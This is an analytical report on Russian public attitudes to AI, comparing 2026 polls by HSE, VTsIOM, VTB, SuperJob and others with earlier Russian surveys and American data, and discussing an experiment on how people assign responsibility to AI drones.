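- The actor was a human, a remotely piloted drone or a drone equipped with AI.
- The actor belonged either to the participant's own country or to the opposing one.

Together these made 48 descriptions (8 × 3 × 2). Each participant read eight of them, chosen at random, so each description received about 184 ratings. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible the actor was for the act and how aware it was of the consequences. The responsibility score was the average of the two answers. Participants also answered two questions about how freely and how independently the actor behaved, which gave a score for agency, the capacity to act of one's own accord.

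Zernova and Rodionova recruited participants on 27–29 March 2023 through the online platform Yandex.Toloka, where people do small tasks for pay. Of 1,888 volunteers, 1,103 remained after the researchers removed answers that were incomplete, inattentive or unusually slow. Participants were aged 18 to 54, with an average of 31.5.

Humans received the highest scores for both responsibility and agency, followed by AI drones and then remotely piloted drones. For agency, the type of actor explained about a third of the variation that the other factors in the model left unexplained (a partial η² of 0.334). The mission explained about 1%, and the country that ordered it explained 0.1%.

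Remotely piloted drones received a low responsibility score, but participants were rating only the drone, and most would presumably have blamed the operator if they had been able to. An AI drone has no operator making each decision, and participants seem to have assigned it some of the responsibility that an operator would otherwise bear. Because they did not have to divide a fixed amount of blame, the experiment cannot show how much would remain with the commander who sent the drone or the company that built it.

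The responsibility score also combines two ideas. Someone who thinks an AI drone can register the consequences of a strike might therefore give it a higher score without believing that it deserves blame. Participants' answers to the two questions were very closely correlated (0.88), so most either saw little difference between the ideas or did not consider it.

Several features of the study limit how far its findings apply to civilian life. Participants answered a little over a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when drones were constantly in the news. Soldiers also work within a chain of command that has no close equivalent in a school or a clinic. The participants all earned money from online tasks, and none were over 54. Drones act physically, whereas most AI that Russians use produces text for a person to act on.

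The order of the scores will probably carry over to peaceful uses of AI better than their size. Zernova and Rodionova based their hypothesis on earlier studies that had found the same pattern with peaceful technologies, and their experiment extended it to a war between states. Russians would therefore probably hold a bank's autonomous lending program more responsible for a wrongful refusal than a program that only displays the file to a loan officer. This could benefit the bank, since a program cannot pay compensation.

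Participants' trust in drones significantly affected how much agency they attributed to the actors, but how often they used technology did not (*p* = 0.81). Taken with HSE's finding about skill, this may mean that experience with technology makes people more willing to delegate to a machine without making them see it as more of an independent actor. The two studies measured different things in different samples, so this explanation is tentative.

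If people assign more responsibility to machines that act more independently, they may assign less to themselves. HSE's 58% would then probably fall as Russians move from chatbots that answer questions to systems that book appointments or make payments for them. Zernova and Rodionova did not ask participants about their own responsibility, but researchers could easily adapt their design to test this by replacing the military missions with payments and benefit claims, and having participants rate the responsibility of the user, the official and the developer as well as the program.

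## Other Russian polls of 2026 on benefit and harm

At least three other Russian polls of 2026 included questions similar to HSE's about the effect of AI. In one VTsIOM poll, people who expected AI to benefit them outnumbered those who expected harm by 3.4 to 1, close to HSE's 3.7 to 1. In another, slightly more people felt concerned about AI than excited, with a ratio of excited to concerned of 0.8 to 1. In a survey for the bank VTB, positive views outnumbered negative ones by 1.9 to 1, but only on AI's effect on memory, attention and thinking.

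Neither FOM nor the Levada Center, Russia's best-known independent pollster, seems to have published a poll on this question in 2026, though either may have asked it in a survey that drew little attention.

### VTsIOM on personal benefit

VTsIOM surveyed 3,209 adult internet users between 25 and 27 June and published the results on 30 July. According to the newspaper Sankt-Peterburgskie Vedomosti, 64% expected the development of AI to bring them personally more benefit than harm over the next three to five years, and 19% expected more harm. The other 17% gave neither answer.

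If both samples were random, the 95% interval for VTsIOM's ratio would run from 3.08 to 3.69, and HSE's from 3.43 to 4.05, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. But VTsIOM asked about the respondent's own future and HSE asked about AI's effect in general, which weakens the support that the agreement gives the HSE result.

Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. The heading of Karpenko's report for Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, described the result as 64% of Russian citizens supporting the spread of AI. VTsIOM had questioned only internet users, and people can expect to gain from a technology without supporting its spread. A translator, for example, might work faster with AI but not want clients to start using it.

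In the same poll, RIA Novosti, a state news agency, reported that 58% of respondents used neural networks at least once a week, 23% one to three times a month and 13% less often. These must be shares of users only, because they add up to 94% and only 78% of respondents had used the tools in the past year. VTsIOM's own review confirms this for the 58%. About 45% of Russian internet users therefore use neural networks at least once a week. If HSE counted only regular users as "users", this supports the assumption that they made up about half of its sample.

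Other answers suggest why so many people expected to benefit. When VTsIOM asked respondents to name the main advantage of neural networks in their own words, 33% mentioned speed and saving time, while only 8% mentioned accuracy and the quality of answers. Among people who did not use neural networks, 44% said they had no suitable tasks and 36% said they knew too little about what neural networks could do. Neither reason implies hostility to AI, and someone with no use for it today can reasonably expect to have one in five years.

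### VTsIOM on excitement and concern

Seven weeks earlier, on 9 and 10 May, VTsIOM had asked 1,600 adults from the same online panel a different set of questions, taken from a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American research organization. The main question, as worded in Pew Research Center (2026), asks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. They can answer "more excited than concerned", "more concerned than excited" or both equally. Pew varies the order of the first two answers and always puts the mixed one last.

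In Russia, 21% were more excited than concerned, 25% were more concerned than excited, and 47% felt both equally. The four-point lead for concern is only just outside the margin of error of about 3.3 points. VTsIOM titled its review *ИИ, который тревожит (американцев) и воодушевляет (россиян)* ("AI that worries Americans and inspires Russians"). Russians were more enthusiastic than Americans, but "inspires" overstates their enthusiasm, since slightly more of them were concerned than excited.

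The May poll also found that 41% of respondents rated AI's benefit to society as high and 52% rated its risks as high, according to the economic news agency Prime. These were separate questions, so the same person could answer "high" to both. If the two answers were unrelated, about 21% of respondents did so, and many of them would probably have chosen the mixed answer in the HSE survey.

People can see high risks in AI, as 52% did in the May poll, without thinking it does more harm than good. Most people know that cars kill, but few would call their overall effect negative. The May poll is therefore compatible with HSE's negative share of 11%, but it shows that a low negative share can coexist with widespread worry.

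### VTB on thinking and jobs

About half the respondents to VTB's February survey of larger towns and cities felt that AI services affected their memory, attention and thinking. According to www1.ru, 32% considered the effect positive and 17% negative. These figures add up to 49%, so they are evidently shares of the whole sample, and the other half noticed no effect or had no opinion.

The ratio of 1.9 is therefore a poor measure of attitudes to AI as a whole. Many people who worry about their memory may still think AI is a good thing, so VTB's lower ratio is not evidence against HSE's. If anything, it is surprising that favorable answers led by nearly two to one on a question likely to make people think about mental laziness.

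VTB's respondents were more worried about work. A quarter feared that their employer would replace them with AI in the next five to ten years. Only 7% had come across a case of someone losing a job to AI, and about another 21% had heard of one. Valery Fedorov, the head of VTsIOM, told RIA Novosti in November that Russians, unlike people in Western countries, are sure that AI will not be able to replace them at work.

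Fedorov's statement can be true of most Russians but not of a large minority. That minority may be larger than 25% among people with jobs, because a sample of all adults includes pensioners and others without an employer. If 65% of VTB's respondents worked and only they could say they were afraid, the 25% who said so would be about 38% of workers.

The 25% who feared for their jobs is also more than twice the share in the HSE survey who called AI's overall effect negative. If the urban sample resembled the HSE panel, at least 14% of respondents feared for their jobs without calling the overall effect negative. Some of them probably gave the mixed answer, and others may have thought AI would be good for the country but bad for them.

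### Comparison of the four polls

| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Sample | Method | Subject of the question | Mixed answer | Positive | Negative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSE | 4–27 August | 6,452 adults | Online panel | Effect of AI | Yes, 40% | 41% | 11% | 3.7 |
| VTsIOM, personal benefit | 25–27 June | 3,209 internet users | Online, from a panel recruited by telephone | Benefit or harm to oneself in three to five years | None reported | 64% | 19% | 3.4 |
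| VTB | February | 1,500 adults in settlements of over 100,000 | Not reported | Effect on memory, attention and thinking | None reported | 32% | 17% | 1.9 |
| VTsIOM, feelings | 9–10 May | 1,600 internet users | Online, from a panel recruited by telephone | Excitement or concern about AI in daily life | Yes, 47% | 21% | 25% | 0.8 |

The favorable share ranges from 21% to 64%, well below the more than 80% who consider AI useful in Sber's monitoring. People can much more easily call AI useful than say they are more excited than concerned about it, since even a critic may find it useful for tasks such as translating menus. HSE's question falls between these two in how favorable a view it requires, and its 41% falls between their results.

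### The middle option

The American sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser studied middle answers in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) by asking random halves of a sample the same question and offering only one half a middle answer. Offering one typically raised the share who chose it by 10 to 20 percentage points, and most of these people would otherwise have taken a side. Among those who still took a side, the balance between the two usually changed little.

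A missing middle option should increase both the positive and negative shares, while a more favorable sample should increase the positive share and reduce the negative one. The change in the negative share is therefore a rough way to tell the two effects apart.

VTsIOM's poll on personal benefit fits the first pattern, with a positive share 23 points higher than HSE's and a negative share 8 points higher. If HSE had dropped the mixed answer, and 23 of the 48 points outside the two sides had moved to the positive side and 8 to the negative, its result would have matched VTsIOM's 64% positive and 19% negative, with 17% in neither group. The people who moved would have favored AI by nearly three to one, which is plausible if the mixed group leans the same way as everyone else.

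VTsIOM probably did not show respondents a mixed answer in that poll, or did not show it prominently. Only 17% took no side, whereas 47% of the same panel had chosen the mixed answer in May.

Two American polls suggest how much a middle option can affect answers about AI. Gallup (2026) offered one, and 52% of Americans said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 39% said it does more harm, leaving at most 9% who said it does more good. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked, without a middle option, whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, and 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

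Both shares were larger in the Quinnipiac poll than in Gallup's, as expected, the favorable by about 25 points and the unfavorable by 16. The ratio of favorable to unfavorable answers was 0.6 in Quinnipiac's poll and 0.2 in Gallup's, so a middle option may shift the ratio as well as the shares. The comparison is only an illustration, because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, and people tend to judge AI's effect on themselves less harshly.

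### Personal benefit and the effect on society

The negative share in VTsIOM's two polls fell from 25% in May to 19% in June. The middle option cannot explain this drop, because removing a mixed answer can only add people to the positive and negative answers. The drop of 6 points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, and both samples came from the same panel. Opinion may have changed a little in seven weeks, but the change of question is a much more likely cause.

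A question about personal benefit makes people think of what they do with AI themselves, which is mostly looking things up and saving time. A question about the growing use of AI in daily life also brings to mind what others do with it. The May poll shows how unpopular some of those uses are:

- 68% would think worse of a political candidate on learning that AI had written the candidate's speech.
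- 45% would think worse of a news article that AI had helped to create.
- 44% would think worse of a treatment plan that AI had drawn up.

A person who is happy with a chatbot at work can dislike all three.

American data give a rough idea of the size of this effect. In February 2026 Pew asked Americans how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years (chart *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative than positive*). According to the blog prorevnews, which reposted an article from the technology site Futurism, 40% expected a negative impact on society and 31% on themselves, so the share for society was about 1.3 times as large.

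If the same were true in Russia, about 25% would expect harm to society, compared with the 19% who expect personal harm. VTsIOM's ratio would then fall from 3.4 to 2.6, even if the share of positive answers stayed the same. HSE's ratio of 3.7 is therefore about what one would expect from VTsIOM's poll if HSE's respondents were thinking of themselves, but rather high if they were thinking of Russia.

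### Present and future

HSE's question seems to concern the effect AI has now, or perhaps its development in general, while VTsIOM asked about the next three to five years. It is hard to say which question should produce the higher ratio. Asking about the future could raise the positive share, because non-users who see no benefit today may expect some later, but it could also raise the negative share, because people expect to lose their jobs in the future.

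VTB asked about replacement by AI within five to ten years, which is mostly beyond the period VTsIOM asked about. An accountant who expects AI to make the work easier until 2031 and to take it over in 2034 could truthfully tell VTsIOM that AI would bring more benefit, and tell VTB that the job was in danger. VTsIOM might have found a lower ratio if it had asked about the next ten years.

### Differences between the samples

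HSE reports results for "Russians" and VTsIOM for "internet users", but both surveyed people online, so the absence of offline Russians cannot explain any difference between their results. VTB's survey left out villages and small towns, where fewer people probably use AI. This should have made its results more favorable, so its lower ratio most likely comes from the question it asked.

The polls differ more in how they recruit respondents. VTsIOM invites people to its online panel during daily telephone interviews, for which it dials random mobile numbers, according to its summary of its July and August 2025 polls. Technology enthusiasts therefore have less opportunity to select themselves than on a panel that anyone can join.

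Differences between the panels are unlikely to explain the whole gap between HSE's 3.7 and the 0.8 in VTsIOM's May poll. Both questionnaires had a mixed answer, and similar shares chose it. HSE's positive share was 20 points higher and its negative share 14 points lower, as would happen with a more favorable sample. But to produce the whole gap, people who like AI, compared with people who dislike it, would have to be 4.4 times as overrepresented on HSE's panel as on VTsIOM's. Most of the gap must come from the difference between judging AI's effect and reporting one's feelings about it, though a smaller difference between the panels could easily contribute.

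HSE's survey and VTsIOM's poll on personal benefit differ in at least three ways: whose benefit respondents had in mind, the period, and how the panel was recruited. They probably differ in the middle option too. Some of these differences may cancel out. VTsIOM could isolate the effect of recruitment by asking its own panel HSE's exact question.

Until then, a much lower true ratio fits the two polls almost as well. If HSE's panel overrepresents people who like AI by a factor of 1.5, its ratio of 3.7 corresponds to a true ratio of about 2.5. If VTsIOM's panel had no such bias, but asking about personal benefit raised the ratio by a factor of 1.3, as in the American data, VTsIOM would find a ratio of about 3.2, close to its actual 3.4.

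## How Russian opinion has moved since 2023

In April 2023, 33% of Russians considered the rapid spread of neural networks bad for humanity and 29% considered it good, according to a FOM poll reported in Interfax's *A third of Russians think rapid spread of AI endangers humanity* (2023). HSE's 2026 survey found 11% negative and 41% positive. The ratio of favorable to unfavorable answers rose from 0.9 to 3.7, but differences between the two polls could account for most of that rise. Changes were smaller in surveys that repeated the same question, and not all of them were in AI's favor.

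### FOM's poll of April 2023

FOM surveyed people less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Few Russians had used such a tool by then, so most respondents were probably judging neural networks by what they had heard. Those who expected harm mentioned mental decline, unemployment, growing dependence on AI and technical failures that could kill people, while those who expected benefits mentioned automated work, an easier life and better access to information.

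FOM's sample also included many more undecided people, 24% against at most 8% in HSE's. With undecided people excluded, the favorable share rises only from 38% in 2023 to 45% in 2026, while the unfavorable share falls from 43% to 12% and the mixed share grows from 18% to 43%. A visible middle option could explain part of the larger differences in the unfavorable and mixed shares, but such options usually draw people from both sides, and here only the unfavorable share fell.

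The wording of the questions probably matters more. FOM asked about rapid development and the good of mankind, and the word "rapid" may have suggested a loss of control. In 2026, VTsIOM got ratios of 3.4 and 0.8 from the same panel by asking different questions. Those ratios differ by a factor of about four, close to the factor of 4.2 between the FOM and HSE ratios.

The results by age suggest that differences between the samples also explain part of the change. In FOM's survey, 52% of people aged 18 to 30 gave the favorable answer, almost the same as the 53% of people aged 18 to 29 in HSE's. If young people made up 15% of both samples, the favorable share among everyone older would have risen from about 25% to 39%. Among people over 60, the unfavorable share fell from 40% to 12%.

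FOM probably interviewed people at home, so its sample could include older Russians without internet access. But their absence from HSE's panel can't explain the whole drop. Even if 30% of people over 60 were offline and all of them viewed AI unfavorably, while the rest answered as HSE's panel did, the unfavorable share in that age group would be 38%, still below FOM's 40%. Some of the drop must come from the change of question or from older Russians changing their minds.

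FOM does not appear to have published a later poll with the same question. A single repeat with the same wording and kind of interview would be a better measure of how opinion has moved than any comparison with the HSE survey.

### Fear for jobs, 2023 to 2024

The Institute of Socio-Political Research of the Russian Academy of Sciences repeated a question about AI in its yearly survey, "How are you, Russia?". Levashov and Grebnyak (2024), both of the institute, report the results in *Экспансия искусственного интеллекта* ("The expansion of artificial intelligence"), a study supported by a Russian Science Foundation grant. Interviewers questioned 1,700 people in June 2023 and another 1,700 between 23 March and 8 April 2024, in the same 22 regions. The institute set quotas for sex, age, education and place of residence.

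The share of respondents who saw a danger that neural networks and AI will shrink Russia's labor market fell from 55% to 44%. The share who saw no such danger barely changed, from 24% to 23%, while the share who could not say rose from 21% to 33%. For random samples of this size, a change of more than about 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

People who used AI were more worried about the labor market than people who did not:

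- 63.5% of those who used it for work saw a danger.
- 57.1% of those who used it in their free time did so.
- 52.6% of those who used it for study did so.
- 46% of those who knew of AI but did not use it did so.
- 14.4% of those who did not know what it was did so, and most of this group could not answer.

Levashov and Grebnyak conclude that knowledge and practical skill lead to greater fear. Another explanation is that people who use AI at work tend to have the office jobs it could most easily take over. Either way, the growing number of users is unlikely to explain why fear fell, since users were more fearful than non-users.

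This pattern may not conflict with HSE's 2026 finding that users are the group most favorable to AI. Someone who finds a chatbot very useful may, for that reason, expect it to eliminate jobs. A growing number of users could therefore raise both approval of AI and fear of job losses.

The article also argues that worry about employment gave way to worry about disinformation, fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Its own survey figures offer little support for this. The share of people who said information on the internet gave them a pessimistic picture of the future fell from 45% to 33% over the same period. Another survey provided better evidence a year later.

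### The household survey of 2024

In the institute's 2024 survey, 57% of respondents knew of neural networks but did not use them, and 18% did not know what they were. That leaves about a quarter who used AI. An online panel would reach very few people in the 18%, although they matter a good deal for estimates of national opinion.

HSE's household survey, RLMS-HSE, included questions about AI in its 2024 round. Roshchina, Strebkov, Roshchin and colleagues (2026) use them to study how many Russians are aware of AI, how they use it and what they think of it. Their article, *Отношение россиян к искусственному интеллекту* ("Russians' attitudes to artificial intelligence"), appeared in issue 16 of the survey's bulletin. They also draw on a multi-country survey that the polling company Ipsos ran for Google in 2023.

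The second source is better for comparing Russia with other countries than for measuring change in Russia between 2023 and 2024. Ipsos normally runs its multi-country surveys online, whereas RLMS interviewers visit people at home. Lower awareness in the Russian data could therefore mean that Russians know less about AI, or just that RLMS interviewers reached people whom Ipsos would have missed.

A household sample gives a better estimate than an online panel of how many people have never heard of AI or never used it. It can also show how use varies within a family. The survey can record both a student who uses a chatbot every day and a grandparent at the same address who has never seen one, while an online panel would probably include only the student. Researchers can then examine whether older people learn about AI from younger relatives.

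The long history of RLMS is an even greater advantage. *Российский мониторинг экономического положения и здоровья населения НИУ ВШЭ* (Dorofeeva, Kozyreva, Kosolapov and colleagues, 2026) describes the survey's methods and research uses. RLMS returns to many of the same households every year and asks about income, work, health and satisfaction with life. Researchers could take people who used AI in 2024 and look up their earnings and satisfaction in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If they were already more satisfied than others, AI cannot have been the cause. RoAIRR has no earlier record of its respondents.

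A single round of AI questions in RLMS cannot show a trend. Repeating them could show which households have since taken up AI and whether their opinions have changed. The 2024 data are also about two years older than HSE's online survey, and AI use grew quickly in between, so they are a better guide to who was left out then than to how many people use AI now.

### The same respondents in 2024 and 2025

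ROMIR and HSE's School of Communications surveyed 2,500 people aged 18 to 65 in both 2024 and 2025. They chose people who used IT at a relatively advanced level, so the results do not describe Russians in general. But about 2,030 people took part in both years, which makes the study unusually good at detecting change.

ROMIR and the School of Communications (2025) report in *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* ("Information technologies as Russians perceive them") that the share of respondents who used AI rose from 27.3% to 39.2% within a year, and the share who used it several times a week rose from 7.7% to 17.3%. In a sample of 2,500, the first increase amounts to about 298 more users. Newcomers to the study cannot explain this increase, because about 91% of the 470 newcomers would have had to be users if the number of users among repeat respondents had not changed. Many repeat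 respondents must have started using AI during the year.

General feelings about technology changed much less. The share who were not worried about how far it had entered everyday life rose from 39.5% to 42.6%, while the share who were worried barely changed, from 24.9% to 24.3%. Within both groups, the firmest answers became more common, which is a small sign that opinion was dividing. A plain "yes, I am worried" rose from 6.7% to 8.8%, and a plain "no" from 19.2% to 21.7%.

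In 2025, 61.5% of respondents thought information technology as a whole does good, and 37.1% considered it dangerous. The organizers found that respondents had come to treat "artificial intelligence" almost as another name for information technology, so these answers are relevant to AI but are not the same as opinions about AI itself.

Several worries grew by 7 or 8 percentage points. The share concerned about less face-to-face contact rose from 47.2% to 55.0%, and the share concerned that nobody would be able to trust photographs, videos or calls rose from 44.3% to 51.1%. Concern about unethical use of AI by corporations or states rose from 41.2% to 49.5%.

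By contrast, the share of respondents worried that technology would replace them or a close relative at work fell from 34.5% to 29.1%, and the share who thought this likely fell by 9.5 points to 32.4%. The share prepared to learn a new profession fell from 26.6% to 18.7%, as one would expect if fewer people felt at risk. The share who thought AI, robots or technology in general might well threaten humanity's existence also fell, from 37.3% in 2024 to 27.0% in 2025.

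These results fit Levashov and Grebnyak's account of changing worries better than their own figures do. Russians in this sample became less afraid of losing their jobs and more afraid of being deceived. The timing differs slightly because Levashov and Grebnyak were writing about the year before.

The table shows the shares of respondents who also considered AI better or worse than human intelligence at five kinds of task, based on the reports on the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

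| Task | AI better, 2024 | AI better, 2025 | AI worse, 2024 | AI worse, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 61.8% | 63.5% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Analyzing information | 53.9% | 40.8% | 18.8% | 25.3% |
| Learning | 37.1% | 31.3% | 32.1% | 35.2% |
| Generating new ideas | 28.3% | 29.0% | 42.1% | 38.0% |
| Creative work | 14.6% | 15.4% | 58.1% | 51.8% |

The largest change was in analysis, where the share who considered AI superior fell by 13 points. The share who considered it worse and the share who could not say each rose by about half that much.

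ROMIR's president, Andrey Milekhin, gave a different account, saying that experience is convincing a growing share of people that AI is inferior to humans in creative work and in generating new ideas. He concluded that "practice wins over myths", according to ROMIR. In the sample as a whole, however, the shares holding each of these views fell. His claim may still be true of AI users alone, but the totals suggest disappointment with AI's analysis rather than its creativity.

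### Workers' fears and expectations, 2025 to 2026

The most recent repeated questions come from SuperJob, a Russian recruitment service. In June 2026 its research center surveyed 3,000 economically active people (normally those who have a job or are looking for one). Asked whether they were afraid of the development of AI, 49% said no, down from 55% in 2025. Another 13% said they were afraid, and 38% could not say. The teachers' newspaper Uchitelskaya Gazeta (2026) reported the results in *Многие россияне, в том числе учителя, не боятся искусственного интеллекта* ("Many Russians, including teachers, are not afraid of artificial intelligence").

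If SuperJob questioned 3,000 randomly chosen people in each year, the 6-point fall in the share who were neither afraid nor undecided is well outside the margin of error of about 2.5 points. But a recruitment service may find many of its respondents among its own visitors, so a change in who visits the site could affect the result. The fall also does not prove that fear grew, because the share who could not say may have risen by the same 6 points.

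Respondents who did not fear AI outnumbered those who did by 3.8 to 1, almost exactly the ratio of positive to negative answers in the HSE survey. The match is probably a coincidence, since people may not fear AI if they think it is useless, and a large group of workers was undecided.

In the same survey, respondents thought AI could do an average of 28% of their work tasks, down from 31% a year earlier, CNews reported. The share who thought it could do none of them rose from 18% to 24%.

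Most of the fall in the average comes from the growing group of workers who said AI could do none of their tasks. If the averages include these workers, the rest thought AI could do about 38% of their tasks in 2025 and about 37% in 2026.

Expectations of AI vary by age and sex. Respondents under 35 thought, on average, that AI could do 31% of their tasks, and 20% said it could do none. Among those over 45, the average was 23%, and 28% said it could do none. Men's average was 31% and women's 26%, which may reflect their jobs as much as their view of technology. One older respondent said results are best when a person checks everything at the final stage.

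A second article in Uchitelskaya Gazeta carried the headline *Россияне стали меньше доверять ИИ* ("Russians have come to trust AI less"). The answers to SuperJob's question do not quite show this, because a plumber who says AI can do none of the job may still trust a chatbot completely on other subjects.

### Sber's six years of monitoring

Sber's monitoring covers the longest period. A laboratory at the bank has tracked Russian public perceptions of AI for six years, starting well before ChatGPT's release. Argumenty i Fakty covered the results in July 2026 and reported in its headline that more than 80% of Russians support AI's development.

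Supporting AI's development is different from considering AI useful, though the newspaper's headlines equate the two. A single high figure also can't show whether support has risen or fallen. Sber's figure would be a large rise if support was 60% six years ago, but a slight fall if it was 85%. When more than 80% already agree, there is little room for a further rise, so a question on which opinion is more evenly split would be better at detecting growing enthusiasm.

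### Warmer, cooler or more divided

None of the repeated questions shows a change as large as the FOM and HSE results suggest. VTsIOM's question on where AI should be used is the closest to a direct check, and it drew almost the same answers in 2026 as in 2023. If Russians had moved from an even split to almost four to one in favor, the share who reject AI altogether should have fallen sharply.

Russian attitudes to AI have probably warmed somewhat since spring 2023. Fear for the labor market declined in the year after FOM's poll, and by 2025 fewer respondents in the ROMIR study expected a catastrophe. Most of this change seems to be early alarm subsiding, with little new enthusiasm. SuperJob's results suggest that attitudes cooled slightly between 2025 and 2026, but only among people in the labor market.

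Opinion also shows small signs of division. In the ROMIR study, more people gave firm answers on both sides, and in SuperJob's survey the number of skeptics grew while everyone else's expectations stayed about the same. Neither result shows two hostile camps. In the 2026 HSE survey, the mixed answer was still about as common as the positive one, and more than a third of SuperJob's respondents could not say whether they were afraid.

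The ROMIR study recorded growing use of AI and falling expectations of it in the same year, among largely the same people. Use rose by 12 points, while confidence in AI's ability to analyze information fell by 13. One explanation is that people learned from experience. Their confidence fell for analysis, where a user may notice weak reasoning, but held steady for finding information, the most popular use of AI.

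New users' disappointment probably doesn't explain the whole fall. A 13-point fall is about 327 people, more than the net increase of 298 users, so practically every new user would have had to lose confidence. Some longer-standing users or people who had never tried AI probably also became more doubtful. Non-users may have repeated what they read in the news in 2024, then grown more cautious as the excitement faded. ROMIR could distinguish between these explanations by comparing how new users, existing users and non-users among the 2,030 repeat respondents changed their answers.

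The two trends also measure different things, so use can rise while SuperJob's average falls. The first is the number of people who use AI, and the second is the average share of their work that people think AI could do. If an accountant starts asking a chatbot about tax rules once a week, the number of users rises by one, even if the accountant thinks AI could do only 5% of the job. If a nurse who once expected AI to take over a third of the paperwork now thinks it can do none of the work, the average falls.

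HSE found that most people who use AI for work or study use it for no more than a quarter of their tasks. This fits the picture of wide but shallow use, as does ROMIR's remark that its most anxious group of respondents continue to use even the technologies they expect to cause harm. A rising number of users is therefore weak evidence that Russians are becoming more favorable to AI.

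## Russia compared with other countries

Russians are much less worried about AI than Americans. In a comparison that VTsIOM published on 22 June 2026, 25% of Russian internet users were more concerned than excited about AI, against 50% of Americans. But the United States is among the most worried countries in the world, and Russia looks less unusual compared with most others.

### VTsIOM's comparison with Pew

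The Russian figures come from VTsIOM's May poll of 1,600 internet users, which reused questions from Pew. Pew had surveyed 5,023 American adults from 9 to 15 June 2025, and *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025) reported the results. The table combines that report's figures with those VTsIOM, Prime and TASS gave for the two countries.

| Answer | Russia, 2026 | United States, 2025 | Difference in points |
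|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 21% | 10% | +11 |
| More concerned than excited | 25% | 50% | −25 |
| Both equally | 47% | 38% | +9 |
| AI's benefits to society are high | 41% | 25% | +16 |
| AI's risks to society are high | 52% | 57% | −5 |
| AI should play a big role in detecting financial crime | 61% | 35% | +26 |
| AI should play no role in selecting jurors | 38% | 47% | −9 |
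| AI should play no role in governing the country | 59% | 60% | −1 |
| AI should play no role in religion | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| Would think worse of a candidate whose speech AI wrote | 68% | 71% | −3 |
| Would think worse of a news article made with AI | 45% | 56% | −11 |
| Would think worse of a treatment plan drawn up by AI | 44% | 45% | −1 |

The main American figures match Pew's. The weekly Argumenty Nedeli reported that 37% of Americans gave the mixed answer, one point below the figure in Kennedy and colleagues. VTsIOM described the American respondents as internet users, but Pew's sample represents all adults, and Pew interviewed some respondents by telephone.

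VTsIOM concluded that Russians are more enthusiastic about AI than Americans but draw similar limits, with both accepting it less in sensitive areas. The answers on government, religion and medical treatment support the claim of similar limits, since the two countries differ by at most one point. They agree less on juries and news articles, where Russians are 9 to 11 points more tolerant of AI.

Russians and Americans differ more about AI's benefits than about its risks. The shares who rate the benefits as high differ by 16 points, and the shares who rate the risks as high differ by only 5. More than half of Russian internet users rate the risks as high, so their lower concern probably comes more from expecting greater benefits than from overlooking the risks.

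In the United States, 15% rated both the benefits and the risks of AI as high, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025). This is close to the 14% expected if the two answers were unrelated (25% of 57%). The same assumption gives 21% for Russia, which would make this combination of views more common there than in the United States.

The largest difference in the table is on financial crime, where 61% of Russian respondents want AI to have a big role, compared with about 35% of Americans. Most Americans still accept AI in this field. Kennedy and colleagues report that 70% would give it at least a small role.

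### How well the two surveys match

The main result, a 25-point gap in concern, is too large to be explained by chance, since the margin of error for random samples of these sizes is about 2.5 points. The 11 months between the surveys probably made little difference either, at least on the American side. A Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June 2026 found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% were equally concerned and excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

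Including offline Russians could not close the gap either. Even if they were 10% of adults and all more concerned than excited about AI, the share of Russians who are more concerned than excited would rise only from 25% to 32.5%.

The effect of translation is harder to assess. Russian coverage of the poll uses the verbs *bespokoit* ("worries") and *voodushevlyaet*, which is closer to "inspires" than to "excites". Some Russians who enjoy using a chatbot may have hesitated to call it inspiring, so the translation may understate their enthusiasm. VTsIOM could test this by randomly giving bilingual respondents either the Russian or the English version. However, the question about benefits contains no emotional words like these, and it also produced a wide gap.

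The two samples also differ in how much they use AI. Prime reports that 19% of the Russian respondents used AI almost constantly, compared with 5% of the Americans, and that 59% of Russians and 47% of Americans considered themselves well informed about it. Since users tend to be more favorable to AI, heavier use could explain some of the difference in attitudes.

American data suggest that it accounts for only part. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 what effect AI would have on the United States over the next decade. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* gives these results:

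| Group | Positive | Negative | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17% | 42% | 32% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% | 38% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% | 31% |
| Non-users | 11% | 46% | 20% |

American heavy users of AI gave about three negative answers for every two positive ones, so American opinion would still be negative on balance if everyone used AI heavily and shared their views. Among these heavy users, 34% expected a negative effect, while 16% of Russian non-users in the HSE survey saw one. The questions differ, but something other than how much people use AI must account for much of the gap between the two countries.

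### Other American surveys

The American result does not depend on Pew's wording. Our World in Data, a research website based in Oxford, compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) and found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), from the polling center AP-NORC, reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Pew's February figures were 63% and 2% (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). VTsIOM's comparison did not cover this question.

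Americans have also become more negative about AI. The share who believe it does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% within a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, which cites polling by Gallup and Bentley University.

Among Americans, attitudes to AI have worsened most in young adults. In 2021, those under 30 were the most excited age group in Pew's surveys, with 25% saying they were more excited than concerned and 31% more concerned than excited. By June 2026, only 11% were more excited and 55% were more concerned. Young Russians remain more favorable than the Russian average, with 53% of HSE's respondents under 30 calling AI's effect positive. The gap between the two countries may therefore be widest among people of student age.

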